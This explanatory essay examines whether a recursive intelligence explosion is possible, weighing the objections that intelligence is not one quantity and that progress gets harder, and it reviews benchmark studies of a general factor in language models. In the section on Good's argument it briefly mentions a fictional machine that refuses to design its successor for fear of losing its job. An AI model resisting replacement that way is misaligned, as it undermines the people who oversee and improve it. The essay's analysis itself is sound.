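# The complexity fallacy and the complexity brake: can machine intelligence outgrow the difficulty of improving it?

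## The intelligence explosion argument and the two objections to it

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence driven by recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems helps to build a better one. People who expect an explosion think it would end in superintelligence, a system that far exceeds people in almost every intellectual task. Many of them think this would happen within years of the first machine that outdoes its designers.

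Much of the criticism of this forecast rests on doubt that machines can think at all. Two objections grant that machines can match people but still deny that an intelligence explosion would follow. The first is that the forecast wrongly treats intelligence as a single quantity that can rise without limit. The second is that each advance makes the next one harder to find, and this difficulty grows faster than the machines' ability to cope with it.

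### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing during the Second World War, set out the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It fills three sentences of a long paper that is mostly about how brains store memories and meanings. In numbered steps it runs like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. (Good offers this as a definition.)
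2. Designing machines is one of those activities. (He treats this as plain fact.)
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. (He infers this from the first two steps.)
4. There would then be an intelligence explosion, and it would leave human intelligence far behind. (His word here is "unquestionably".)
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make. (He attaches a condition: the machine must be docile enough to tell us how to control it.)

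Good hedged almost everything around this argument. He thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build such a machine before 2000, and "fairly probable" that if a machine of ordinary human intellect were possible, doubling the budget would make it ultraintelligent. He valued the machine at a million times one estimate of what the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth to the world, but was unsure whether that value would be positive or negative. He left only the fourth step unhedged. Six years earlier, in the lecture *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he had written that an explosion would "clearly occur" once a good enough machine went to work on a better one.

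Yet step 4 requires much more than step 3, which establishes only that there will be one better machine. For an explosion, that machine has to build a better one, and so on through many generations, without the gains dwindling. Each successor also has to be better at designing machines, not just at some other task such as translation. Good did discuss one way the chain might break, citing a science fiction story about a machine that refuses to design its replacement for fear of losing its job. He answered that the machine could improve itself bit by bit with new equipment. He did not consider in that discussion that the machine might try to improve itself and fail.

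Later philosophers made these hidden assumptions explicit. David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), stated the steady gain from one generation to the next as a premise, and Nick Bostrom recast the question as whether effort outpaces resistance.

### Vinge and Kurzweil

Good's article drew little notice at the time. The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge brought the idea to a wider public with *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which used the word "singularity" for the moment when technology produces minds greater than human ones. Vinge adopted Good's idea of runaway improvement and added that nobody could predict what would follow, since the new minds would set the course of events and every human model of the future would fail. Besides intelligent computers, he listed as possible routes large networks that might "wake up", people working in very close union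 with machines, and biological improvement of the brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued from history. He plotted the computing speed that $1,000 bought in 49 twentieth-century machines. This figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He saw this trend as part of a much longer curve that began with the first living cells. Each stage of evolution, and then of technology, supplies the tools for the next, he argued, and when one technology reaches its limit, another replaces it. He estimated that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

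Kurzweil's account also includes feedback, but he and Good differ on where and when it operates. For Kurzweil, it has always run through the whole of civilisation, which is why he can extend the curve and read dates off it. For Good, it begins when machines take over the design of machines, and from then on the old curve is a poor guide. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who sides with Good, pointed out the conflict in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argued that extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099 assumes that superhuman chip designers would work at the human pace.

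The two views therefore require different evidence. A stall in chip speeds would weaken Kurzweil's argument but not the fourth step of Good's. A century of smooth progress by human engineers cannot show what happens when machines replace them.

### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

"Explosion" is a loose word, and the dispute is easier to follow with an equation. Write A for a machine's capability, on whatever scale, and suppose that it rises at a rate proportional to some power of its present level:

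dA/dt = kAᵖ

The exponent p measures how strongly current capability helps to produce more capability. If p is 0, it doesn't help, and growth is linear. If p is 1, doubling capability doubles the rate of improvement, and growth is exponential. If p is 2, doubling capability quadruples the rate, and growth is hyperbolic. In the table, all three cases start at a capability of 1, with k set to 1.

| Time t | Linear: 1 + t | Exponential: eᵗ | Hyperbolic: 1/(1 − t) |
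|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1.999 | 2.72 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.72 | no finite value |

The doubling times explain the last column. Under linear growth, each doubling takes longer than the one before. Under exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time, here about 0.69 units, so the curve eventually passes any finite level but never reaches infinity in finite time. Under hyperbolic growth, the first doubling takes half a unit and each later one takes half as long as the one before. These times add up to 1, so infinitely many doublings fit into one unit of time. Mathematicians call the point where the curve goes vertical a singularity.

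The exponent need not be near 2 to produce a singularity. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), the roboticist Hans Moravec worked out the general case. An exponent of 1.1 puts the singularity at time 10, and by the same formula 1.01 puts it at time 100. As the exponent falls to 1, the singularity recedes to infinity and growth becomes exponential. Of the three kinds of growth in the table, only hyperbolic growth has a singularity, but growth can also be faster than exponential without having one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the example dA/dt = A log A, which outgrows every exponential but does not reach infinity in finite time.

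Moravec had earlier shown how Kurzweil's kind of curve might turn into Good's. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), he assumed that each added unit of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers by a fixed factor. If people do the research at a steady pace, knowledge grows linearly and computer speed exponentially, which is Moore's law. If the computers do the research instead, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to their speed, and the exponential becomes a hyperbola. Moravec himself thought the first assumption "surely too optimistic", because much new knowledge makes older knowledge obsolete rather than adding to it. The model still produced a singularity when he weakened the assumption so that speed grew only as the square of knowledge, but growth was exponential when speed was merely proportional to knowledge.

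Hyperbolic growth breaks down in practice because each cycle of a real process takes time. In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster fitted a hyperbola to the history of world population and got an infinite number of people on Friday 13 November 2026, though the exact day was mostly a joke, according to Slate Star Codex Abridged's *1960*. According to the same account, a population can at most double in a generation, even in the best conditions, so its doubling time has a floor. Machines also have generations, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that a mathematical singularity requires the time between them to shrink rapidly towards zero. It is hard to see how experiments and chip factories could speed up that much.

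Hardly anybody expects literally infinite growth. In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), Anders Sandberg listed infinite progress in finite time among nine meanings of "singularity" and remarked that few if any people find it plausible. Kurzweil explained in his *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006) that he meant the horizon of a black hole, past which it is difficult to see, rather than a point of infinity. Nothing in nature grows forever, but that does little to weaken the forecast. If capability levels off at a million times its starting level, a hyperbola could still describe most of the climb well, and the final level would still be far above human ability.

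### The two objections

The first objection concerns what it means for one machine to be "better" than another. Good's argument relies on a chain of machines, each more intelligent than the last, and so treats intelligence as a single quantity, like height, that can always increase. Critics reply that intelligence is a bundle of different abilities, which suit different tasks and need not improve together. Vinge, though not a critic, gave a useful example when he doubted that running a dog's mind at enormous speed for a thousand years would produce any human insight. A machine could likewise become much faster without thinking more deeply. If there is no single scale, "far more intelligent than people" may have no definite meaning, and a machine that improves in one ability may not get better at designing machines. A second, independent part of the objection is that intelligence might have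 an upper limit even if it can be measured on a single scale.

The second objection is that even if intelligence can be placed on a scale, moving up it may get harder. Early discoveries are often easier, and later ones require more knowledge and more experiments. A smarter machine is a better researcher, but it also faces the problems that its less able predecessors could not solve. Yudkowsky compares self-improvement to nuclear fission. If each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, the reaction runs away, and if it sets off fewer than one, the reaction dies down. Chalmers gives an example of the second case, in which a 10 percent gain in intelligence leads to a gain of 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Each generation is still more intelligent than the last, but the total gain levels off at about 21 percent.

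Milder versions of the objection allow capability to grow without a ceiling. If the exponent in the equation above is one half, capability grows with the square of time. That progress would be steady and possibly impressive, but it would not be an explosion, because each doubling would take longer than the last.

Vinge anticipated this objection in 1993, when he imagined what we would see if the singularity failed to arrive. He suggested that hardware progress would level off because people could not automate the complexity of the design work. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves coined the objection's usual name, the complexity brake, in 2011. The variant spelling "complexity break" is slightly misleading, since Allen and Greaves meant the kind of brake that slows a car. "Complexity fallacy", as a label for the first objection, has no recognised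 author or standard definition. "Fallacy" is the critics' word, and whether the forecasters have reasoned badly is an open question.

Neither objection implies the other, though people often treat them as one. Temperature is a single quantity, yet cooling a gas towards absolute zero gets harder with every fraction of a degree. Intelligence could likewise be a single quantity that is very hard to raise. Or there might be no general intelligence, only many separate skills. If programming, mathematics, chip design and running experiments all improved tenfold every year, machines would still surpass people, whether or not those skills had anything in common. Chalmers restates the argument along these lines, with a capacity such as programming ability that amplifies itself and raises other abilities with it.

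Proving or refuting the first objection, that intelligence is not one thing, therefore does not settle whether an explosion will happen. The objections also depend on different evidence: correlations between test scores bear on whether intelligence is one thing, while the effort each new discovery takes bears on how hard intelligence is to raise. The objections can still reinforce each other, because if the skills are separate and research needs all of them, the slowest to improve limits overall progress.

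### A live question in 2026

In a 2017 survey of machine learning researchers, half said the intelligence explosion argument was unlikely or quite unlikely to be broadly correct, and 29 percent said it was likely or quite likely to be. In 2026 some of the most prominent people in the industry talked as if the explosion were under way. In July Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said "we are now in the singularity", and Elon Musk made the same claim that month. Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, dated its start to 1 January 2026. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that it had begun that year. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was a little more reserved and spoke of "the foothills of the singularity".

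Several of these people run companies that gain from the belief, and they may not all mean the same thing by the word. Altman also described the transition as "one crazy exponential" with no decisive tipping point. This is Kurzweil's view (the middle column of the table), and a person could accept it while rejecting Good's fourth step. Their claims do have some basis, because AI developers already use AI systems to write code for new AI systems and to run experiments aimed at improving them. Good's loop has started, with people still doing part of the work, and the disagreement is now about whether each round of gains will lead to a larger one or a smaller one.

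## Whether the argument needs intelligence to be a single quantity

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the best-known book on the subject, contains a diagram that shows intelligence as a line, with mice near one end, Einstein further along, and plenty of room beyond him for machines. People who deny that intelligence is a single quantity are mostly objecting to that picture.

### The critics' case

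The technology writer Kevin Kelly bluntly rejects the idea that intelligence can be ranked along a single line in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). He compares that line to the old ladder of nature, which ranked fish below reptiles, reptiles below mammals and mammals below people. He argues that the ladder is a myth because a cockroach has as long an unbroken run of successful ancestors as a person. Kelly thinks a ladder of intelligence is no better, since there is no clear way to rank an octopus, a parrot, a cat and a gorilla. A squirrel remembers where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but does poorly at most other kinds of thinking. Because minds combine many kinds of thinking, each of which can vary, Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase.

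Kelly also argues from engineering that no design can be the best at everything. A Swiss army knife, for example, does many jobs but none of them very well. Two centuries after the industrial revolution, machines as a class outdo people at running, lifting and cutting, yet no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. Kelly expects artificial minds to multiply into unfamiliar kinds in the same way. He compares this to the Cambrian explosion, when many new forms of animal appeared in the seas, rather than a nuclear explosion.

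The philosopher Vincent Müller made the charge more cautiously in the 2020 text of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*. He wrote that Kurzweil and Bostrom "seem to assume" that intelligence has one dimension and that the set of intelligent agents is totally ordered, though neither discusses intelligence at any length. The remark was made in passing, and the entry's 2026 revision omits it. It fits Bostrom better than Kurzweil. Bostrom describes a machine that reaches a human baseline, then the combined level of all humanity, and then surpasses both, which is hard to make sense of without a scale. Kurzweil often writes about narrow systems becoming broader, which is a matter of how many things a system can do.

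Fodor (2018), in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, argued that Bostrom relies on a single scale only some of the time. He found three meanings of "intelligence" in the book:

- the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that people can do
- a measurable quantity on a single dimension, something like IQ
- skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends

Bostrom argues that a machine more intelligent than people would be better than people at building AI, because building AI is one of the things people do. This follows if intelligence means the ability to do everything people can do. But he also argues that the machine's intelligence would grow at a rate proportional to its present level, which requires intelligence to be a measurable quantity. Fodor objects that if intelligence is a mixture of abilities, there is no single number to put into the growth equation, and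 if it is a single number, a machine might have a great deal of it, pass every IQ test and still be useless at building better AI. Good's argument has the same gap, since he defines his machine as a better designer but leaves it less clear what would then explode.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) develop the objection most fully in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general when it covers a wider range of both. The possible goals and environments are enormously numerous, and there is no natural way to list or weight them. People do badly at most of them. We cannot detect electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in our heads, and almost any human plan fails in interstellar space. A single score would therefore depend on what its makers chose to count.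 One model might score a system's intelligence at 3.56, while another, about as plausible, might score it very differently.

They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence" rather than a "familiar intelligence" that works like ours. It would be superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others, and liable even within one area to combine insight with mistakes that few people would make. Their main example is image classifiers, which an attacker can cause to mislabel a picture by changing it in ways that no person can see. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the classifiers were responding consistently to features of the data that people cannot perceive, although critics had taken the errors as proof that the classifiers understand nothing. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, neither one absurd mistake nor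 a high IQ score shows how capable a system is overall.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel take part of this view from the philosopher Susan Schneider, who calls such uneven machines "savant systems". They think machines that surpass us in some abilities but not others are much more likely than a superintelligence that beats us at nearly everything. They also argue that if intelligences have no linear order, whatever grows exponentially in an intelligence explosion cannot be intelligence.

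### Total and partial orders

In a total order, any two items either tie or can be ranked, as people's heights can. In a partial order, some pairs have no ranking. Suppose we call one system more intelligent than another only if it is at least as good in every ability and better in one or more. That rule gives a partial order, as three invented systems show.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
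| Programming | 90 | 60 | 95 |
| Mathematics | 80 | 70 | 85 |
| Planning experiments | 30 | 60 | 65 |
| Average, equal weights | 66.7 | 63.3 | 81.7 |
| Average, half the weight on experiments | 57.5 | 62.5 | 77.5 |
| Lowest score | 30 | 60 | 65 |

A is better than B at programming and mathematics but worse at planning experiments. Under the rule, C outranks both, but A and B are not tied and neither outranks the other.

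A weighted average lets us rank A and B, but the ranking depends on the weights. With equal weights A beats B, and with half the weight on experiments B beats A. If programming and mathematics share the remaining weight equally, the lead changes when experiments get 40 percent. A reader who sees only the final scores can't tell that the order depends on this choice. The choice of units matters in the same way, because marking the experiments test out of 200 instead of 100 has the same effect as doubling its weight. Using an average is also a choice. If a project is only as good as its weakest part, the lowest score is a better summary, and B leads by 60 to 30.

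So the critics are right about A and B. But C ranks above both under any set of positive weights, because it is better at everything. An intelligence explosion requires only a sequence of machines in which each outranks the one before, not a ranking of all possible minds, and a partial order can contain such a sequence of any length.

The usual definition of superintelligence doesn't need a total order either. Bostrom defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains of interest, which is roughly how C compares with A and B. This definition makes sense even if nobody can rank an octopus against a cat, so Kelly's word "meaningless" is too strong. His own list of possible minds includes one that can create a greater mind that can create a yet greater mind, which is more or less the machine Good described.

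The remaining part of the objection is a prediction that real machines will be related like A and B, with each new one better in some respects and worse in others. That could well happen, but it would stop an explosion only if the new machines were worse at something the next round of design requires. A machine that designs excellent successors but cannot fold a shirt is a strange intelligence in Chilson and Schwitzgebel's sense, and it could still continue the cycle of improvement.

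### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, in a 2017 essay later updated and republished in The Intrinsic Perspective, tried to show that no machine could be like C across the board. He grants that a single measure of intelligence exists, because the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as its performance summed over all possible problems, with simpler problems counting for more. Hoel notes that Einstein would score badly on this measure, since most possible problems are like spotting two identical pixels on a television screen. A superintelligence can therefore be defined, but Hoel thinks nobody can build one, just as no organism could be hardier than a tardigrade, multiply faster than bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas all at once.

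He supports this with the "no free lunch" theorem of David Wolpert and William Macready. It implies that if an algorithm does better than others on one class of problems, it does correspondingly worse on the rest.

For example, a searcher opens three boxes one at a time until a prize turns up. Each box either holds a prize or doesn't, which makes eight possible arrangements. If all eight count equally, a clever searcher does no better than any other, because the contents of one box carry no information about the others. Whatever order the searcher chooses, a prize turns up in the first box opened in four arrangements, in the second in two and in the third in one, and the remaining arrangement has no prize. But if the third box always holds a prize, a searcher who has learned this will open it first and do better on average than one who hasn't.

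The theorem thus shows that no method beats any other on average over every conceivable problem, counted equally, but almost all of those problems have no pattern to find. The theorem allows a machine to get better at physics without getting worse at chemistry, because the losses can fall entirely on patternless problems that nobody will ever need to solve. As one of Hoel's readers replied, it doesn't stop people from being better than lizards at a huge variety of things.

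Hoel concedes that the theorem takes no account of how likely each problem is to exist, and he rests his case on a looser "principle" that adapting a system to one task handicaps it at others. This is an empirical claim, and later evidence counts against it. His original essay cited Julian Togelius, who tested simple game-playing programs and found none that did well across a range of computer games. In a later note, Hoel accepted that single systems now do very well at many different tasks and said he expects to see human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime, though he still thinks true superintelligence is impossible. A system that is already as good as its resources allow can improve at one task only by getting worse at another, but the theorem gives no reason to think that people are anywhere near that point.

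### Exponential on which scale?

A forecast of exponential growth needs more than a total order, because a ranking can place C ahead of A without measuring how many times better C is. Walsh (2016) pointed out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends entirely on the scale. Suppose a machine scores 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 in successive years, which is exponential growth. Replacing each score with its base-2 logarithm gives 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which is linear growth. Both scales rank all machines identically, so the claim that intelligence is growing exponentially has no definite meaning unless there is some reason to prefer one of them.

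A change of scale can also make hyperbolic growth linear. If capability A is 1/(1 − t), its logarithm still goes to infinity as t approaches 1. But 1 − 1/A equals t, so on that scale capability rises in a straight line towards a limit of 1 at the singularity.

Kelly and Kurzweil ran into the same difficulty. Kelly asked for evidence that AI was improving exponentially, and Kurzweil replied that each new level of ability takes an exponential improvement in computation and in the complexity of algorithms, so the levels arrive linearly. Kelly took this to be almost the opposite of an explosion, since only the effort was growing exponentially. But that depends on how much ability each level adds. If each one were like the step from a monkey to a person, machines advancing at a steady rate would still soon surpass us.

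Sceptics also need a scale to claim that each gain in intelligence is half as large as the last. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) distinguishes relative from absolute growth. Going from 1 to 2 is the same relative growth as going from 2 to 4, and the same absolute growth as going from 2 to 3. Exponential growth accelerates only in absolute terms. Thorstad grants the concept of general intelligence for the sake of argument, but asks what "intelligence" means in the claim that machine intelligence has grown 33-million-fold in fifty years.

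Chalmers admits that for almost any measure on which his argument works, there is a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. He would accept only measures that agree well enough with our intuitive sense of intelligence. This standard is rather soft because our intuitions about minds far above our own are probably unreliable. It seems better to measure something that already has units, such as how many weeks a machine needs for a research project that takes a skilled team a year, or the year in which a machine first designs a better chip than any person can. Rescaling intelligence doesn't change either result. Walsh calls his own point a quibble and goes on to assume that some reasonable scale exists.

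### If the abilities rise together

Physical fitness, like intelligence, combines several abilities. One person may sprint better and another jump higher, but people who are good at one tend to be good at the other, so "she is fitter than he is" is usually informative. Comparisons of overall intelligence could be informative for the same reason. If abilities are strongly correlated, one number can roughly summarise them, and the choice of weights matters less because most sensible choices produce nearly the same ranking.

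Apart from test scores, there are two reasons to expect a machine's abilities to be correlated. The same training method can produce many abilities at once, and developers have an incentive to fix a system's worst weakness, just as a car maker would not pair a good engine with a bad gearbox.

This reply assumes that the correlation will hold for machines not yet built. Chalmers himself warns that abilities that go together in people may not do so in artificial systems. Correlations can also fail at the extremes. The fastest sprinters in a school are probably among its better distance runners, but Olympic sprinters do not win marathons. Strong selection for one ability can raise it without raising the others, and an intelligence explosion would take machines far towards the extreme.

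Correlation also does not establish causation. Taller children read better because they are older, so making a child taller would not improve their reading. Recursive self-improvement works only if a rise in general ability makes the machine better at designing its successor.

### If a few abilities improve one another

It is also possible to do without the single number. A commenter on Fodor's essay called the question of a single quantity a red herring, since an AI could make self-reinforcing progress on several variables at once. The mathematics supports the commenter. Let P be programming ability and E the ability to plan experiments. Both start at 1, and each grows at a rate set by the other:

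dP/dt = E and dE/dt = P

P and E then both grow as eᵗ, so growth is exponential even though no single variable represents intelligence. But if E cannot improve and stays at 1, P grows only linearly, as 1 + t. This version of the argument therefore has to assume that every ability the loop depends on can improve, or that the others can make up for any that can't.

Chalmers's restatement, built on a self-amplifying capacity such as programming ability, is more general. He calls that capacity G and adds a capacity H that we care about, such as some kind of reasoning. He needs two premises:

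1. We can create systems with more of G than we have, and from then on any gain in G brings at least a proportional gain in the ability to create systems with G.
2. For any level of H, there is a level of G high enough to guarantee it.

If the first machine exceeds us in G by a factor δ, it can create one that exceeds it by at least the same factor, and after n generations G has grown by at least δⁿ. With gains of 10 percent per generation, G passes a hundred times our level in the forty-ninth. Then H has to rise as well, by the premise that links them. (All this is on condition that no disaster intervenes and that the machines, or we, are willing to continue.)

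Thorstad, a firm sceptic, accepts that a restatement of this kind may work and instead criticises the assumptions about growth. But the restated argument still depends on single quantities. Its premise about G applies the proportionality thesis to one capacity, and "proportional" has no meaning until G has a scale. A critic can also ask whether programming is one ability or several. Chalmers allows for capacities that jointly amplify one another, as P and E do above.

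The premise about H is weaker than it looks, because it would be true even if H rose by only one point each time G rose a hundredfold. Those 49 generations would then add only about one point to H. Chalmers partly answers this by arguing that the machines in the main line need not have H themselves, as long as they become able to build other machines that have it. An unhappy designer, for example, might build a happy machine. He calls how far capacities increase together "a substantive open question", but suspects that enough of them do for an explosion to be interesting.

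### If skill at AI research is enough

The simplest reply is to define G as skill at AI research, since that is the ability the loop requires. A machine could build a better machine without being able to write poetry or remember where acorns are buried.

Measuring intelligence by its usefulness for building better AI systems greatly weakens the objection that the weights are arbitrary. Each ability then counts for as much as it contributes to the result, so there is a correct way to weigh programming against mathematics, at least in principle, even if there is none for intelligence as a whole. Similarly, we can say which of two athletes is fitter once we know which race they will run. The time a given piece of research takes also provides a natural scale.

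One argument that Walsh counts among the strongest against a singularity bears directly on this reply. He thinks people confuse the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve one's intelligence at it. When he wrote in 2016, deep learning had greatly improved speech and image recognition, but those successes had not improved deep learning itself. People had done that, with difficulty. He notes that people, too, find it much easier to get better at a particular task than at learning in general. His argument is still a good reason not to infer an explosion from, say, excellent translation. It is a weaker objection to the reply about AI research, because that reply concerns the skill Walsh found missing. AI systems now have some of that skill, since developers use them for part of the work.

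AI research also combines several abilities, though far fewer than intelligence does. Researchers choose what to try, write the code, run the experiments and judge the results. The importance of each ability changes as machines improve. Once programming takes almost no time, more skill at it adds little, and progress depends mostly on whatever is then the slowest part of the work. A machine could therefore be vastly better at what limited research last year and hardly better at what limits it now. The reply has to assume that machines improve at each ability as it becomes the limit.

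To conclude that superintelligence will result, the argument must also assume that skill at AI research transfers to other fields. A machine that was superb at AI research and nothing else would build more machines with the same specialty. To have much effect on the rest of the world, these machines would have to get better at other things along the way or build systems that do. Building such systems looks more promising, since much of AI research is about how to make machines learn, and a better learning method can be useful in many fields.

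But a learning method needs something to learn from. A machine that writes a program can test it immediately by running it. Ideas about ageing can't be tested so quickly, and ageing is one of Kelly's examples of a problem that thinking alone cannot solve. Reading and reflecting on everything in print would not reveal how cells age, because much of the necessary data will not exist until somebody does the experiments. Transfer would probably be quick in fields where a machine can easily check its own answers, and slow in fields that depend on clinical trials, new factories or other people's consent.

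## Whether measurements of AI systems show one general ability

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even quite different ones. He proposed that a single general ability, which he called g, contributed to performance on all of them. Researchers now run the same kind of analysis on language models, with models in place of people and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in place of mental tests. Their results help assess the reply that a machine's abilities rise together, so that one number can roughly represent them all.

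### Extracting a general factor

The calculation starts from a table of scores. This invented one has five models and three tests.

| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Images | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 50 | 40 | −48 |
| Q | 50 | 40 | 50 | −39 |
| R | 60 | 60 | 80 | +18 |
| S | 70 | 80 | 70 | +39 |
| T | 80 | 70 | 60 | +30 |

The analyst first standardizes the scores by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its spread. Here every test has an average of 60 and the same spread, so only the subtraction matters. The analyst then calculates the correlation between each pair of tests, which is 0.8 for coding and mathematics and 0.6 for images with either of the others. Finally, the analyst finds the weighted total of the three tests that varies most from model to model, for weights of a given overall size. The weights are about 1 for coding, 1 for mathematics and 0.9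 for images, which has a lower weight because it correlates less strongly with the other two tests. The final column gives the weighted total of each model's points above or below 60.

That column accounts for 78 percent of the variation in the whole table. (The largest eigenvalue of the correlation table is 2.34, and dividing it by the number of tests, three, gives 0.78.) The figure would be 100 percent if the tests were perfectly correlated and 33 percent if they were uncorrelated, because each test would then account for a third of the variation. This minimum depends on the number of tests, so the percentage means little unless that number is known.

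Strictly speaking, this method is principal component analysis. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains that factor analysis also separates the variation that tests share from the variation specific to each one. When the correlations are high, the two methods usually give similar first factors. With either method, the general score can hide large differences in particular abilities. S ranks first in the table although it leads only in mathematics, and R ranks third although it is by far the best with images.

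### Correlation without a common cause

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of Spearman's g. The first is a statistical regularity in test scores, which nobody disputes. The second is a single mental capacity that produces the regularity. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the regularity could arise without such a capacity if each test draws on many small abilities and different tests share some of them.

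Thomson's point can be illustrated with four independent skills and four tests, each of which draws equally on a different set of three skills. Any two tests share two of their three skills, so their scores have a correlation of 0.67, and the first factor accounts for 75 percent of the variance. Yet there is no general ability in this example, and improving one skill does not change the other three.

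A third explanation, mutualism, is that separate abilities help one another develop. All three explanations are consistent with the same table of scores, but they have very different consequences for a machine that improves itself. If there is one underlying capacity, raising it improves every ability. If the tests draw on overlapping skills, a gain in one skill doesn't improve the others. If mutualism is right, a gain in one ability spreads to others, though perhaps slowly. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to change one ability and see what happened to the others.

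### What the studies of language models found

Ilić and Gignac published the largest of these studies in 2024. Krakauer's study followed in 2026. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, also published in 2026, analysed widely used benchmarks and then introduced its own tests.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance on the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
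| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

According to Krakauer, the first factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variance in people's test scores. Language models therefore look more one-dimensional than people, but the comparison exaggerates the difference because the samples range from small or old models that fail most of the questions to recent ones that answer nearly all of them correctly. A sample of people that ranged from toddlers to professors would also show a very strong general factor.

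The choice of tests also matters. Most of these benchmarks are exams with short answers that a computer can mark, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* interprets its 75 percent figure partly as a sign that many of them measure the same thing. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also found a single factor across its benchmarks, but the factor left some content-dependent correlations unexplained, including a negative one between a test of everyday common sense and a test designed to catch popular misconceptions. Ilić and Gignac prefer to speak of general achievement instead of intelligence, since the scores may reflect what models have learned more than how well they handle something new.

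Krakauer thinks the general factor is weakening. It accounted for 92 percent of the variance in scores on four tests among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64 percent among four models released from September 2024, when models that reason at length before answering arrived. Krakauer concedes that four models are too few to confirm anything. Scores on several of the tests were also close to the maximum by then. When every model scores in the nineties, the remaining differences are largely noise, which doesn't correlate across tests.

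He also subtracted the general factor from the five test scores. The ten correlations among the leftover scores averaged −0.24, and seven were negative, which he takes as evidence of specialisation underneath the general factor. However, the subtraction itself mostly accounts for that average. The five tests have nearly equal weights in the factor, so each model's five leftover scores must add up to about zero, and five quantities of equal spread that always add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics correlated positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with writing short programs, which suggests a modest division between hard reasoning and routine execution.

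### Epoch AI's common scale

All these studies need models that have taken the same tests, and tests go out of date within a year or two. The research group Epoch AI got around this by building a single scale for models and tests together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all the possible pairings. They assumed that each model has one capability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

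score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above that difficulty scores 73 percent and a model three units above it scores 95 percent, beyond which further gains in capability barely raise the score. A computer then finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. Two models that never took the same test can be compared through other models whose tests overlap with theirs, as chess ratings compare players who have never played each other.

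GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 1.60 on this scale, and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, and Ho and colleagues fixed them by reference to one commonsense benchmark. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly in a straight line. The same progress is exponential when measured by how long a person would take to do the tasks a model can complete. Ho and colleagues' fitted conversion implies that a gain of 0.55 units multiplies that time by 7.6. The worry about choosing a scale therefore applies here in full, because whether progress looks linear depends on the scale as well as on the models.

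The method assumes one general ability without establishing it. Ho and colleagues say that a single number cannot capture what a model can do. Such a number still predicts scores surprisingly well, accounting for 71 percent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 results and 81 percent on those with more than 40. The prediction errors follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a test of software repair and worse on one that involves working out where images were taken, while Google's Gemini models tended the other way. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, using much the same data, found a second dimension, being good at code but poor at vision and mathematics, and named it "Claudiness".

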